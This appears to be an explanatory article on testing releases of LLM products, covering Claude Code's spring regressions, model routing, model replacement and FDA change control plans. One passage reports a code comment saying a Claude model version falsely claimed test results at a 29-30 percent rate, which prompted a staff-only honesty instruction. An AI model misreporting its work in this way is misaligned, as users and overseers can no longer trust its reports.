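Claude Code's models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and the *effort* setting controls how much they write. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with effort set to high. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

In Anthropic's evals, medium effort scored slightly lower than high effort but was much faster on most tasks and avoided very long waits. Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on April 7 the company restored the old default.

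Anthropic's evals detected a loss in this case, and the company decided that the extra speed was worth it. No offline suite could have measured how its users would weigh a worse answer against a shorter wait. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the evals caught none of the three problems, which isn't right for this one.

The small average loss may also have concealed a larger one on the hardest tasks, but Anthropic hasn't published scores by difficulty.

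Both signals from users were hard to interpret. People often leave default settings alone, so staying on medium effort doesn't mean they liked it, and complaints come from the users who mind most. Anthropic could have run an A/B test that assigned medium effort to a random group, then compared how often that group and other users abandoned or repeated a task.

### A bug that needed an idle session

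Claude Code sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. *Prompt caching* keeps this affordable by reusing the computation from earlier messages, and Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) describes it as essential to long-running agents. But the stored computation expires after a period of inactivity, so the first message after a long break is slow and expensive. According to InfoQ, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described an extreme case in which a user returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (fragments of words) and uses up a significant share of their allowance with one message.

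Anthropic's solution was to shorten the conversation after a session had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code would remove the older reasoning once, then keep all new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, it kept removing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block.

Suppose a developer comes back from lunch and asks Claude to repair a failing test. Claude traces the fault to the program's date handling, then edits a file. A few turns later, the edit is still in the conversation but the reasoning behind it has been removed, so Claude may investigate the same fault again or undo its own work. Users reported such forgetfulness and repetition. Each removal also changed the earlier part of the conversation, so the cache no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected, although the change was meant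 to have the opposite effect.

The code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and daily use by staff. A test that opens a session and finishes five minutes later can't trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One, on how messages queue, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public build. Engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

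Some people regularly use stale sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a short comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on one computer and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones. One heavy user's account isn't enough to tell how common this is, but Anthropic could have found out from its usage records before deciding what to test.

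Finding this bug didn't require judging the quality of any reply. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends two kinds of test that would suit it:

- A *property test* states a rule that should never fail and generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. The rule here would be that reasoning written after a user resumes a session stays in the conversation. The test could vary the number of turns and simulate the clock, so nobody would have to wait an hour.
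- A *differential test* runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. After a simulated break, the two versions' requests to the model should differ only in the old reasoning that the new version removed. With the bug, they would differ more at every turn.

A comparison of cache misses between the two versions after release would probably have exposed the bug too.

### A prompt line that passed weeks of testing

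Claude Opus 4.7 produces longer output than its predecessor. To shorten that output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. The company tested the line internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evals it ran, and shipped it with the new model on April 16.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evals and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One eval showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company took the line out on April 20.

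The original suite was too narrow. Adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't have helped if none of them depended on what the length limit suppressed. An agent can use the text between tool calls to note what it has found and plan its next step, so the limit may have mainly harmed long investigations. Anthropic hasn't said which kind of task got worse.

It also has not said how many evals it ran, how many cases they had or how much their scores vary by chance. A drop this small could be chance unless the evals were large, though that is less likely because both models showed it. Reverting was sensible either way, because it only meant deleting a line that had been in use for four days.

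The harm was harder to notice because the line arrived with Opus 4.7, so Claude Code users had never used that model without it. The line also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic had written it to address a habit of Opus 4.7.

### Removing lines one at a time

Prompt *ablation* means removing one line, rerunning the suite and comparing the result with that of the full prompt. Imagine that the retailer's assistant has a longer prompt than before and a suite of 400 cases:

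| Prompt | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 320 |
| Without "keep replies under 40 words" | 322 |
| Without "verify identity before a refund" | 285 |
| Without "don't explain your steps" | 319 |
| Without both lines about brevity | 344 |

Removing the identity line loses 35 cases, so it stays. Either brevity line is enough to make the assistant skip steps, so removing only one changes almost nothing. An engineer who stopped there would conclude that both are harmless. The engineer has to remove both together to discover that they caused the loss of 24 cases.

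Lines can also interact in the opposite way, harmless separately but harmful together. Ablation does catch this, because removing either line restores the score, but testing one line before the other is added would miss it. Anthropic writes that the length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", which fits this pattern. The post doesn't date the other changes, but if they came after the weeks of testing, those tests covered a prompt that no user received.

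Ablation is expensive. Removing each line of a 40-line prompt in turn takes 41 runs of a 500-case suite, including one run with the full prompt, or 20,500 tasks for each model. At $5 a task, the lower of Bhardwaj's two figures for agent tests, that costs about $100,000. Removing every pair of lines takes another 780 runs, or 390,000 tasks.

A method that needs fewer tests is to remove related lines as a group, such as everything about length, and test them separately only if the score changes. This would have suited Claude Code, whose prompt seems to have had more than one line pushing the model to be brief. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after Anthropic announced the revert. The revert may well have worked, because the wording the user quotes, "short and concise", isn't from the line that Anthropic withdrew.

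### Why three faults looked like random variation

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different sessions on different dates, as overlapping faults in Anthropic's servers had in 2025.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose 10 percent of sessions normally go badly. Medium effort adds 2 points to that rate in the three-quarters of sessions that use the default, the idle-session bug adds 15 points in the fifth that someone resumes after an hour, and the length limit adds 3 points everywhere. These are the shares of sessions that go badly:

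| Dates | All sessions | Resumed sessions, default effort | Sessions never idle, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| March 4–25 | 11.5% | 12% | 10% |
| March 26–April 6 | 14.5% | 27% | 10% |
| April 7–9 | 13% | 25% | 10% |
| April 10–15 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| April 16–19 | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The overall failure rate rises and falls by a few points, which a change in the mix of users or tasks could also cause. The rate more than doubles for people who resume old sessions at the default effort. A colleague who starts new sessions at high effort sees nothing wrong until mid-April and could reasonably doubt those users' complaints.

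Individual complaints were also hard to match to a cause. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, read five transcripts from one user and found that every request had run at high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. In the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning, although the setting allowed it to. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to think on each turn. This feature isn't among the three causes in Anthropic's post, so that list may be incomplete.

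Users' own analyses had problems too. InfoQ credits Stella Laurenzo with an audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude increasingly edited code before researching it. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik (2026), includes a summary with the same figures. It dates the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes, and links it to a different change, which hid the model's reasoning from users. But most of the logs from January, when the tool had supposedly worked well, no longer existed, so the baseline was weak.

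Anthropic could have separated the causes sooner by recording each session's build, effort setting, active experiments and longest idle period, then comparing complaints across sessions that differed on these. It could also have kept a small random share of users on the old version after each change. Comparing them with everyone else would have isolated the effect of that change, even while other changes were under way.

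### Which promised control fits which fault

Anthropic promised several new controls in April. One is a *soak period*, a fixed time during which a change runs for a limited audience before it goes further, so that slow or rare faults have time to appear. The next table matches the controls to the three faults:

| Control | Medium effort | Idle-session bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad evals on each model for every prompt change | No, not a prompt change | No, not a prompt change | Probably |
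| Prompt ablations | No | No | Yes, this is how Anthropic found it |
| Tools for auditing prompt changes | No | No | Would help trace it |
| Soak period and gradual rollout | Probably, through early complaints | Probably, if testers resumed old sessions | Perhaps, but the drop was small |
| More staff on the public build | Perhaps | Perhaps, since most command-line sessions hid it | Perhaps |
| Automated code review with access to more repositories | No | Yes, in a later trial | No |

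The prompt controls suit the length limit but wouldn't have applied to the other two changes. Soak periods and gradual rollouts cover more, but Anthropic promised them for changes that "could trade off against intelligence". Its engineers had considered the idle-session change an efficiency improvement, so they might not have applied the rule to it. A safer rule would cover any change to what the model receives, whatever its purpose.

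Putting more staff on the public build addresses a gap between what staff and customers use. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, an outsider's reading of Claude Code's source code from the time of Opus 4.6, describes prompt lines that existed only in the staff version. One was an instruction to report failed tests honestly. According to a comment in the code, one model version had made false claims at a rate of 29 to 30 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for an earlier one. If that reading is right, staff were testing a more candid assistant than the one customers had. According to other comments, some of the lines were to be released after an A/B test with outside users. That is a careful way to introduce them, but until they are released, staff experience is weaker evidence about the public product.

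Anthropic tested code review on the faulty changes themselves. With access to the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which changes to examine. The company does not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raises on sound code.

### Have the controls worked?

By July, Anthropic had put some of the prompt controls into practice, according to Willison's (2026) interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The system prompt now has an owner who must approve every change, and different models get different prompts. Only Anthropic's most capable models get the much shorter prompt it introduced this summer.

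Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence", when asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt edit improved the product. The team mainly tests whether Claude completes coding tasks, and is adding evals for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue. Wu said that coverage was still incomplete. The shorter prompt's good results on coding evals are therefore limited evidence that it does no harm. The length limit had also passed Anthropic's first evals.

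The Claude Code team also releases changes gradually. According to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, changes go first to staff behind a *flag*, a switch that turns a feature on for chosen users, then to a "latest" channel and later to a "stable" one. Testing on staff first partly conflicts with having them use the public build, because anyone trying new features is no longer running what customers have. A team needs people on both versions, and Anthropic hasn't published how its staff are split between them.

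The best figure so far is the share of changes merged into Claude Code that the team had to revert. It fell by more than 40 percent from June to September, while the number of merged changes more than doubled. That suggests a better process, though the total number of reverts may not have fallen. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had dropped by exactly 40 percent, reverts would have risen by 20 percent. The figures also start in June, after the April reforms, and count only faults that someone noticed. They are a weak measure of answer quality, because a team can damage it without ever reverting the change responsible.

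Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code's code and does most of the reviewing, so author and reviewer may share blind spots. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) reports that a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had passed. These figures come from one developer's logs, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

According to Wu, the team now adds code changes that caused incidents to the eval set for its automated reviewer. Anthropic could test the rest of its release process the same way, by putting the idle-session bug and the length limit back into a trial build and checking whether its current tests and rollout rules stop them.

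## Changing which model answers: routing and model replacement

On August 5, 2025, some requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming feature that let the model read a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more short requests to those servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

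About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people because each person sends so many. At a constant misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, someone who sent 44 independent requests would have a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some people got repeated poor answers while their colleagues saw nothing wrong.

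### Why an average hides a rare fault

Suppose the right servers answer 90 percent of requests well and the wrong ones 60 percent. The last column gives the number of cases needed, before and after the fault, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop:

| What the team measures | Pass rate | Drop | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 89.76% | 0.24 points | About 248,000 |
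| All requests, 16% misrouted | 85.2% | 4.8 points | About 740 |
| Misrouted requests only | 60% | 30 points | About 30 |

Even if every misrouted answer had failed, the average would at first have fallen by only 0.72 points. A team that records which server answered each test needs far fewer cases to detect misrouting. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, about 30 of 3,750 test requests sent through the live system would reach the wrong servers.

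Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the problems users were reporting. The company says this was because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Two other faults appeared in late August, one of which put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints spiked on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

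Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Running them in production matters more for this kind of fault, because a suite that calls the model on a test server bypasses the live router. Adding cases to that suite would not have helped. A simpler check, which needs no quality score, is to count the short requests that reach a long-context server. There should be none, and the server logs would have shown thousands.

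### When the router fails at launch

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT two days after Anthropic's fault began. ChatGPT now had a router that picked the model instead of the user. VentureBeat says it chose among four variants of GPT-5, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. On launch day part of the router, the "autoswitcher", broke. In a post from August 8 reproduced by Willison (2025), Sam Altman wrote that it had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports the same explanation. Altman didn't say how many requests the failure affected.

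A team can prepare for a router outage by switching the router off in a test and running the whole suite on whichever model answers instead. If requests fall back to the cheapest model, the results will show how much quality the product loses during an outage. The team can then decide whether to pay for a stronger fallback.

Altman also announced changes to the "decision boundary", the rule that determines which model answers each request, and promised to make it clearer to users which model was answering. A new decision boundary can make answers worse even when every component works as designed, so it needs to be compared with a baseline, just as a new prompt does.

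### Scoring a routing rule

Each new routing rule sends requests to different models, so testing many rules can be expensive. A team can avoid most of the expense by running every model once on every test case and storing the quality and cost of each reply. It can then score a rule by looking up the stored results for the models the rule would have chosen. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built such a table from about 12,400 prompts and 13 leading models for roughly $2,800, including $500 for LLM judges. *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit for building routers, also tests every router with the same queries, models and metrics, so differences in scores come from the routing.

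Reusing stored replies also removes some noise, as Airbnb's cache does, because only rerouted cases can differ. The team has to rerun a model's column whenever that model or its prompt changes.

Suppose 70 percent of a product's requests are easy and 30 percent are hard. A cheap model correctly answers 95 percent of the easy requests and 50 percent of the hard ones, at a cost of 1 per request. A strong model correctly answers 97 percent of the easy requests and 85 percent of the hard ones, at a cost of 10. The current router sends 10 percent of easy requests and 90 percent of hard ones to the strong model. To save money, an engineer proposes sending only 70 percent of hard requests to the strong model.

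| Rule | Easy | Hard | All | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheap | 95.0% | 50.0% | 81.5% | 1.00 |
| Random mix, 34% strong | 95.7% | 61.9% | 85.5% | 4.06 |
| Current router | 95.2% | 81.5% | 91.1% | 4.06 |
| Proposed router | 95.2% | 74.5% | 89.0% | 3.52 |
| Always strong | 97.0% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 10.00 |

The most informative comparison for a router is a random mix that sends the same share of requests to the strong model. Sending more requests to a strong model raises the score even when they are chosen at random, so the router's contribution is only the improvement over random selection at the same cost. The current router sends 34 percent of requests to the strong model and scores 5.5 points higher than sending it a random 34 percent.

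The proposed router cuts costs by 13 percent and lowers the total by 2.1 points, but hard requests lose 7 points, so the retailer's five-point limit on any slice would hold the change. A gate based on cost per correct answer would approve it, because that figure falls from 4.46 to 3.96. The same measure would also favour sending every request to the cheap model, where the figure would be 1.23.

Two hundred random requests would be too few to test this proposal. About 60 of them would be hard, and the new rule would reroute 12 of those and lose about four correct answers. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the team needs about 500 requests, including about 150 hard ones, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss.

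It also needs a way to decide which cases are hard. If every case the cheap model just failed were counted as hard, the model would look weaker than it is, because it failed some of those cases by chance. Human labels avoid this problem, and so does rating each case by the share of many different models that fail it.

### Errors in the savings and the thresholds

The example assumes that all requests are equally long, which can greatly overstate the savings from routing. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) describes a router that sends 2 percent of requests to a model that costs 25 times as much per token. Compared with always using that model, the router seems to cut costs by a factor of 16.9. If those requests are also 100 times as long as the rest, the true factor is 1.46. The table should therefore hold the actual cost of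 each reply.

Many routers estimate the chance that the cheap model will succeed, and use the strong model when that chance is low. A team might check whether the estimates are *calibrated*, meaning that the cheap model succeeds on about 90 percent of the requests to which the router gives a 90 percent chance. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a calibrated router can still be useless. If the cheap model is right 90 percent of the time and the strong one 99 percent, a router that gives every request a 90 percent estimate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate easy requests from hard ones. To reach 98 percent accuracy, the team would have to send 89 percent of requests to the strong model, and would save almost nothing.

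Like Breck and colleagues, they recommend a minimum quality for each important slice. When a slice must always get the strong model, they would write that into the routing rule, because a cheaper model might meet the minimum on the test cases and be used instead.

### Do routers beat a coin toss?

Commercial routers have done worse than choosing between models at random. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 queries, including coding, maths and office tasks. The baseline chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same cost as the router it was compared with. The routers scored lower than the baseline in all 14 settings, by 1.0 to 10.5 points, and only the smallest shortfall could be due to chance. Limiting the random choice to models that each router could use didn't change the outcome.

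Part of the problem was that routers spread queries over models that were neither the cheapest nor the best for their price. Routers also paid little attention to difficulty, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the usual practice of scoring them by accuracy for a given cost. The weak and strong models both tend to fail on the hardest queries, so paying for the strong one gains little. Queries with short answers are cheap to send to the strong model. When the researchers sent it the fifth of queries with the shortest answers instead of the hardest fifth, accuracy was only 1.6 points lower and the cost was 1.5 percent as much.

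They consider this a way of gaming the score, but it's an excellent trade-off for a team that values every request equally. It becomes a problem when the hard requests are the reason people pay for the product, and a team can detect this problem only by scoring those requests separately.

LLMRouterBench reports more encouraging results. The best router it tested matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7 percent lower cost. Randomly mixing GPT-5 with a weaker model could not do this, because every answer taken from the weaker model lowers the expected score. The figure favors the router, however, because it comes from the cheapest setting that matched GPT-5 on the evaluation data itself. Several other routers, including the commercial OpenRouter, never matched GPT-5's accuracy.

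The two studies are compatible if routers mostly learn to recognise kinds of question. In a comparison of smaller models, Li and colleagues found that the leading routers did about as well as sending each dataset to its best model. That works when new questions resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues fitted one commercial router to their own training data, and it was the only commercial router whose shortfall they couldn't distinguish from chance. A team is therefore more likely to benefit from a router fitted to its own traffic than from one bought ready-made, and it should test that router on requests held back from the fitting. The gain may still be small, since the router that Wang and colleagues designed to avoid the other routers' faults didn't beat the random mix either.

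Some studies also compare routers with an *oracle*, which counts a query as solved if any model's stored answer is correct. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) explains why a router sometimes can't match the oracle's score. If ten models each have an independent 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly, at least one succeeds 65 percent of the time. A router that must pick one model before seeing any answers succeeds 10 percent of the time, however good it is. Across 11 real models, this effect inflated the oracle's score by 0.4 points on easy maths problems and 5.1 points on graduate-level science questions. A large gap between a router and the oracle is therefore weak evidence that a better router is possible.

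### Replacing a model with a cheaper one

A team may decide to replace the strong model entirely with a cheaper one. A non-significant difference between the two on a small test suite doesn't establish that the cheaper model is good enough.

A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the replacement. Before running anything, the team sets a *margin*, the largest loss it would accept. It then calculates a confidence interval for the candidate's score minus the baseline's, and approves the candidate only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin. In each row here, the candidate scores one point lower than the baseline, and the margin is three points:

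| Cases | Lost | Gained | 95% interval for the difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 | 9 | −5.4 to +3.4 | Not approved |
| 2,000 | 110 | 90 | −2.4 to +0.4 | Approved |
| 10,000 | 550 | 450 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Approved |

A gate that blocks only statistically significant losses would reverse both decisions, approving the candidate on 200 cases and rejecting it on 10,000. With 10,000 cases, the candidate is clearly worse, but by an amount the team has already said it can accept. When cases come in clusters, such as several from one user, the interval has to account for the clustering, as the test in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) does.

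The margin should be based on the consequences of a loss. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests deriving it from something like a service agreement or an energy budget rather than choosing a round number. Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 requests a day, a cheaper model would save $450 a day, and each extra failure costs $4 in staff time. The saving pays for about 112 extra failures, or 1.1 percentage points, so a three-point margin would be far too large. Showing that a loss is below 1.1 points takes about 6,200 cases, even if the two models are equally good and disagree on only 10 percent of them. A team with 500 cases can't show this, and should say so before it runs the test.

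Margins written as a percentage of the old score are easy to misjudge. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a target set at 95 percent of a strong model's quality. If that model is 99 percent accurate, the target allows accuracy to fall to 94.05 percent, which means nearly six times as many errors.

The margin has to be fixed early because results often fall close to it. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested on 542 tasks whether compressed coding models were less than three points worse than larger files of the same models. After correction for testing several sizes, the p-value was below 0.001 for the model with 3 billion parameters. It was 0.051 for the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, just above the usual limit. Anyone hoping to use the smaller files would then be tempted to widen the margin slightly. *Confidence Is Not a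 Promise* (2026) guards against this by registering a two-point margin in advance and keeping it for all later accuracy comparisons.

One margin may not be enough if a model can make two kinds of error. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) describes a small model that Airbnb trained to spot content that breaks its rules on pricing and payments. Training raised its F1, a score that combines missed violations and false alarms, from 0.563 to 0.902, matching the best rented models at about 1 percent of their cost. Two of the leading rented models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were also too slow, typically taking about 900 milliseconds for a check that has to finish within 200. But false alarms block legitimate content, and two models with the same F1 can produce very different numbers of them, so a team in this position needs separate margins for false alarms and missed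 violations. With a short prompt, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 96 percent of the violations, but 18 percent of the items it flagged were false alarms.

### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

Sometimes a team has to replace a model. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe what their company, Verint, did when Claude 3 Haiku was approaching retirement. The model used documents to answer questions in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for contact-centre staff.

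Eleven models passed the company's checks on matters such as privacy, cost and regional availability. Two dropped out because they couldn't reliably produce the required XML format. An LLM judge then compared the others with Claude 3 Haiku on Verint's own questions and on 200 from HotpotQA, a public test. People had graded 121 of the answers, which showed that the judge passed about 38 percent of the wrong answers on Verint's questions and 10 percent on HotpotQA. The analysis allows for these errors, which makes the intervals wider. The next table gives the 90 percent intervals for five candidates, in percentage points relative to Claude 3 Haiku, and applies three possible rules:

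| Candidate | Verint's questions | HotpotQA | No measurable loss | Loss below 5 points | Proven gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | −15.9 to −3.6 | −5.6 to +3.0 | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Nova Lite | −4.8 to +6.4 | −1.9 to +6.8 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Gemma 3 27B | −4.8 to +6.0 | −0.7 to +7.6 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Nova 2 Lite | +0.2 to +10.1 | +0.7 to +9.0 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.2 to +16.2 | +2.7 to +10.3 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

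Verint's written procedure is to drop a model for "a measurable decrease in correctness", a test Gemma 3 27B would have passed. Casey and colleagues applied a much stricter rule and dropped the model because its intervals included negative values, so they couldn't be confident that it was an improvement. They dropped Nova Lite for the same reason, though it also declined to answer nearly twice as many HotpotQA questions as the old model. With a margin of three points instead of five, both models would fail on Verint's own questions.

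The stricter rule did little harm here. Verint's main replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3-32B, was more accurate, faster and in a lower price tier. Verint chose Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files. If every candidate had been about as good as Claude 3 Haiku, the rule would have rejected them all just as the old model was about to become unavailable. Writing down a margin in advance would have settled which rule applied.

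The test also used only English questions, although Verint's product works in several languages. For the other languages, the company relied on the number of languages in the new models' training and on published translation results, which are weak evidence of how well the models answer customers' questions in those languages.

### When the old model disappears

A new model version from the same provider can do worse on some questions even when its average score rises. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, running 900 questions 50 times on each model to tell real changes on individual questions from random variation. They counted a model as worse on a question only if the success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three benchmarks, but performance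 got reliably worse on 5.0 to 8.3 percent of the questions.

That upgrade would pass a non-inferiority test on the average, so a team also needs a list of cases that the new model has to pass. Butts (2026) does this in *Building an eval harness for model selection and regression monitoring* for a chatbot about bus services, where an open model might replace Gemini. A "critical" pass rate covers behaviour that must not break, such as staying on topic and working out which dates "last month" means. The suite has only 18 conversation turns, so it can reveal a broken replacement but can't show that a replacement is nearly as good as Gemini. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 15 percent on similar requests.

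Some regressions are easy to fix. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 under marking that ignored small differences in format. A team whose software rejects those differences has a real regression, but it may be able to keep the new model by changing a few lines of code.

This work takes time, and many teams start too late. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five migrations away from retired models happened after the old model had become unavailable. By then a team can no longer run its baseline on new cases or rerun a case whose result looks odd. It can still make a paired comparison if it saved several of the old model's replies to every case in the suite before the retirement date.

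## What a release decision record contains: planned changes to medical AI

Verint wrote down one rule for dropping a model and then applied a stricter one. A company that sells AI-based medical software in the United States has less freedom to do this, because a regulator may have approved the company's rule in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise a significant change to a medical device before the maker can sell the changed version. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes future changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later without applying again.

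### The law and the guidance

Congress created this option in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a change doesn't need a new application if it is consistent with an authorised plan. FDA can require performance standards and labelling, as well as notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

Two of the law's conditions protect the baseline. First, the device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it. Second, if a new device reaches the market by showing that it is equivalent to an older one, the comparison has to use the version of the older device that FDA reviewed, not one its maker later changed under a plan. This prevents a series of changes that FDA never examined from becoming the standard for the next product.

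FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for AI-enabled software. The summary of the current version (2025) describes the same three parts. According to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk, in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the 2025 version also covers which changes still need a new application.

The guidance isn't binding, but some device-specific rules are. One, the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), covers software that takes measurements from medical images. Makers must document planned changes and how they will test them. They also need enough test cases from important groups of patients to report confidence intervals for each group, and the labelling must include a version history.

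Other parts of the regulatory system are unfinished. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that the guidance for devices without AI was still a draft in September. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, so its approach to products such as medical chatbots could still change.

### The three parts of a plan

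The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states whether software or people will make the change, whether every device will receive it, and how often updates will happen. FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.

The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components, which would also suit the retailer's support assistant:

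| Component | What the medical maker sets out | What the retailer could set out |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Sources of new data, how experts determine the right answer, how test data stay separate | Sources of new cases, grading rules, a holdout that prompt writers can't read |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | Which prompts, models or settings may change, and when |
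| Performance evaluation | Measures, statistical tests, acceptance criteria | The release gate and its thresholds |
| Update procedures | How updates reach users, what users learn about them, monitoring | Gradual rollout, release notes, rollback rules |

FDA wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps expose a slow decline in performance. The tests also have to cover functions that the change wasn't meant to affect. If the maker intends to reuse test data, FDA asks how it will keep developers from learning too much about the data.

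The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI learned the combined effect of the changes in its GPT-4o update only after releasing it.

### A plan for the Apple Watch

In July 2023, FDA cleared a plan for changes to the Apple Watch feature that checks for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Innolitics' *Tachogram classification algorithm and confirmation cycle algorithm* reproduces the clearance letter and Apple's summary. FDA had already cleared the feature itself, and Apple's new application added only the plan.

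The feature works in two steps. A classifier decides whether a *tachogram*, a short record of the time between heartbeats, looks irregular. A second algorithm notifies the user if enough tachograms in a given period are irregular. The plan allows these changes:

| Part | Permitted changes | Required result, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Move the threshold for "irregular"; retrain on more data with the same architecture and number of parameters | Equivalent sensitivity and specificity |
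| Notification rule | Change how many tachograms must be irregular, or the period in which they must occur | Equivalent positive predictive value |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the software detects, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it doesn't flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are right. No single change may alter both the classifier and the notification rule. Apple must also finish training each version and lock it before release, so the software doesn't keep learning while people use it.

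Changing one part at a time makes faults easier to trace, but a change to one part can still affect the other. If an alert requires five irregular readings in a row and the classifier wrongly flags 10 percent of normal readings, five false ones in a row would occur once in 100,000 attempts, assuming the readings are independent. At a false-flag rate of 12 percent, it would be once in about 40,000. Readings from the same person aren't independent, so the real effect would probably be smaller. Still, measuring false alerts after a classifier change too would be safer, especially if Apple measures specificity on single readings.

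### When a change fails its test

FDA's guidance uses hypothetical devices to show what happens after authorisation. One is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original's.

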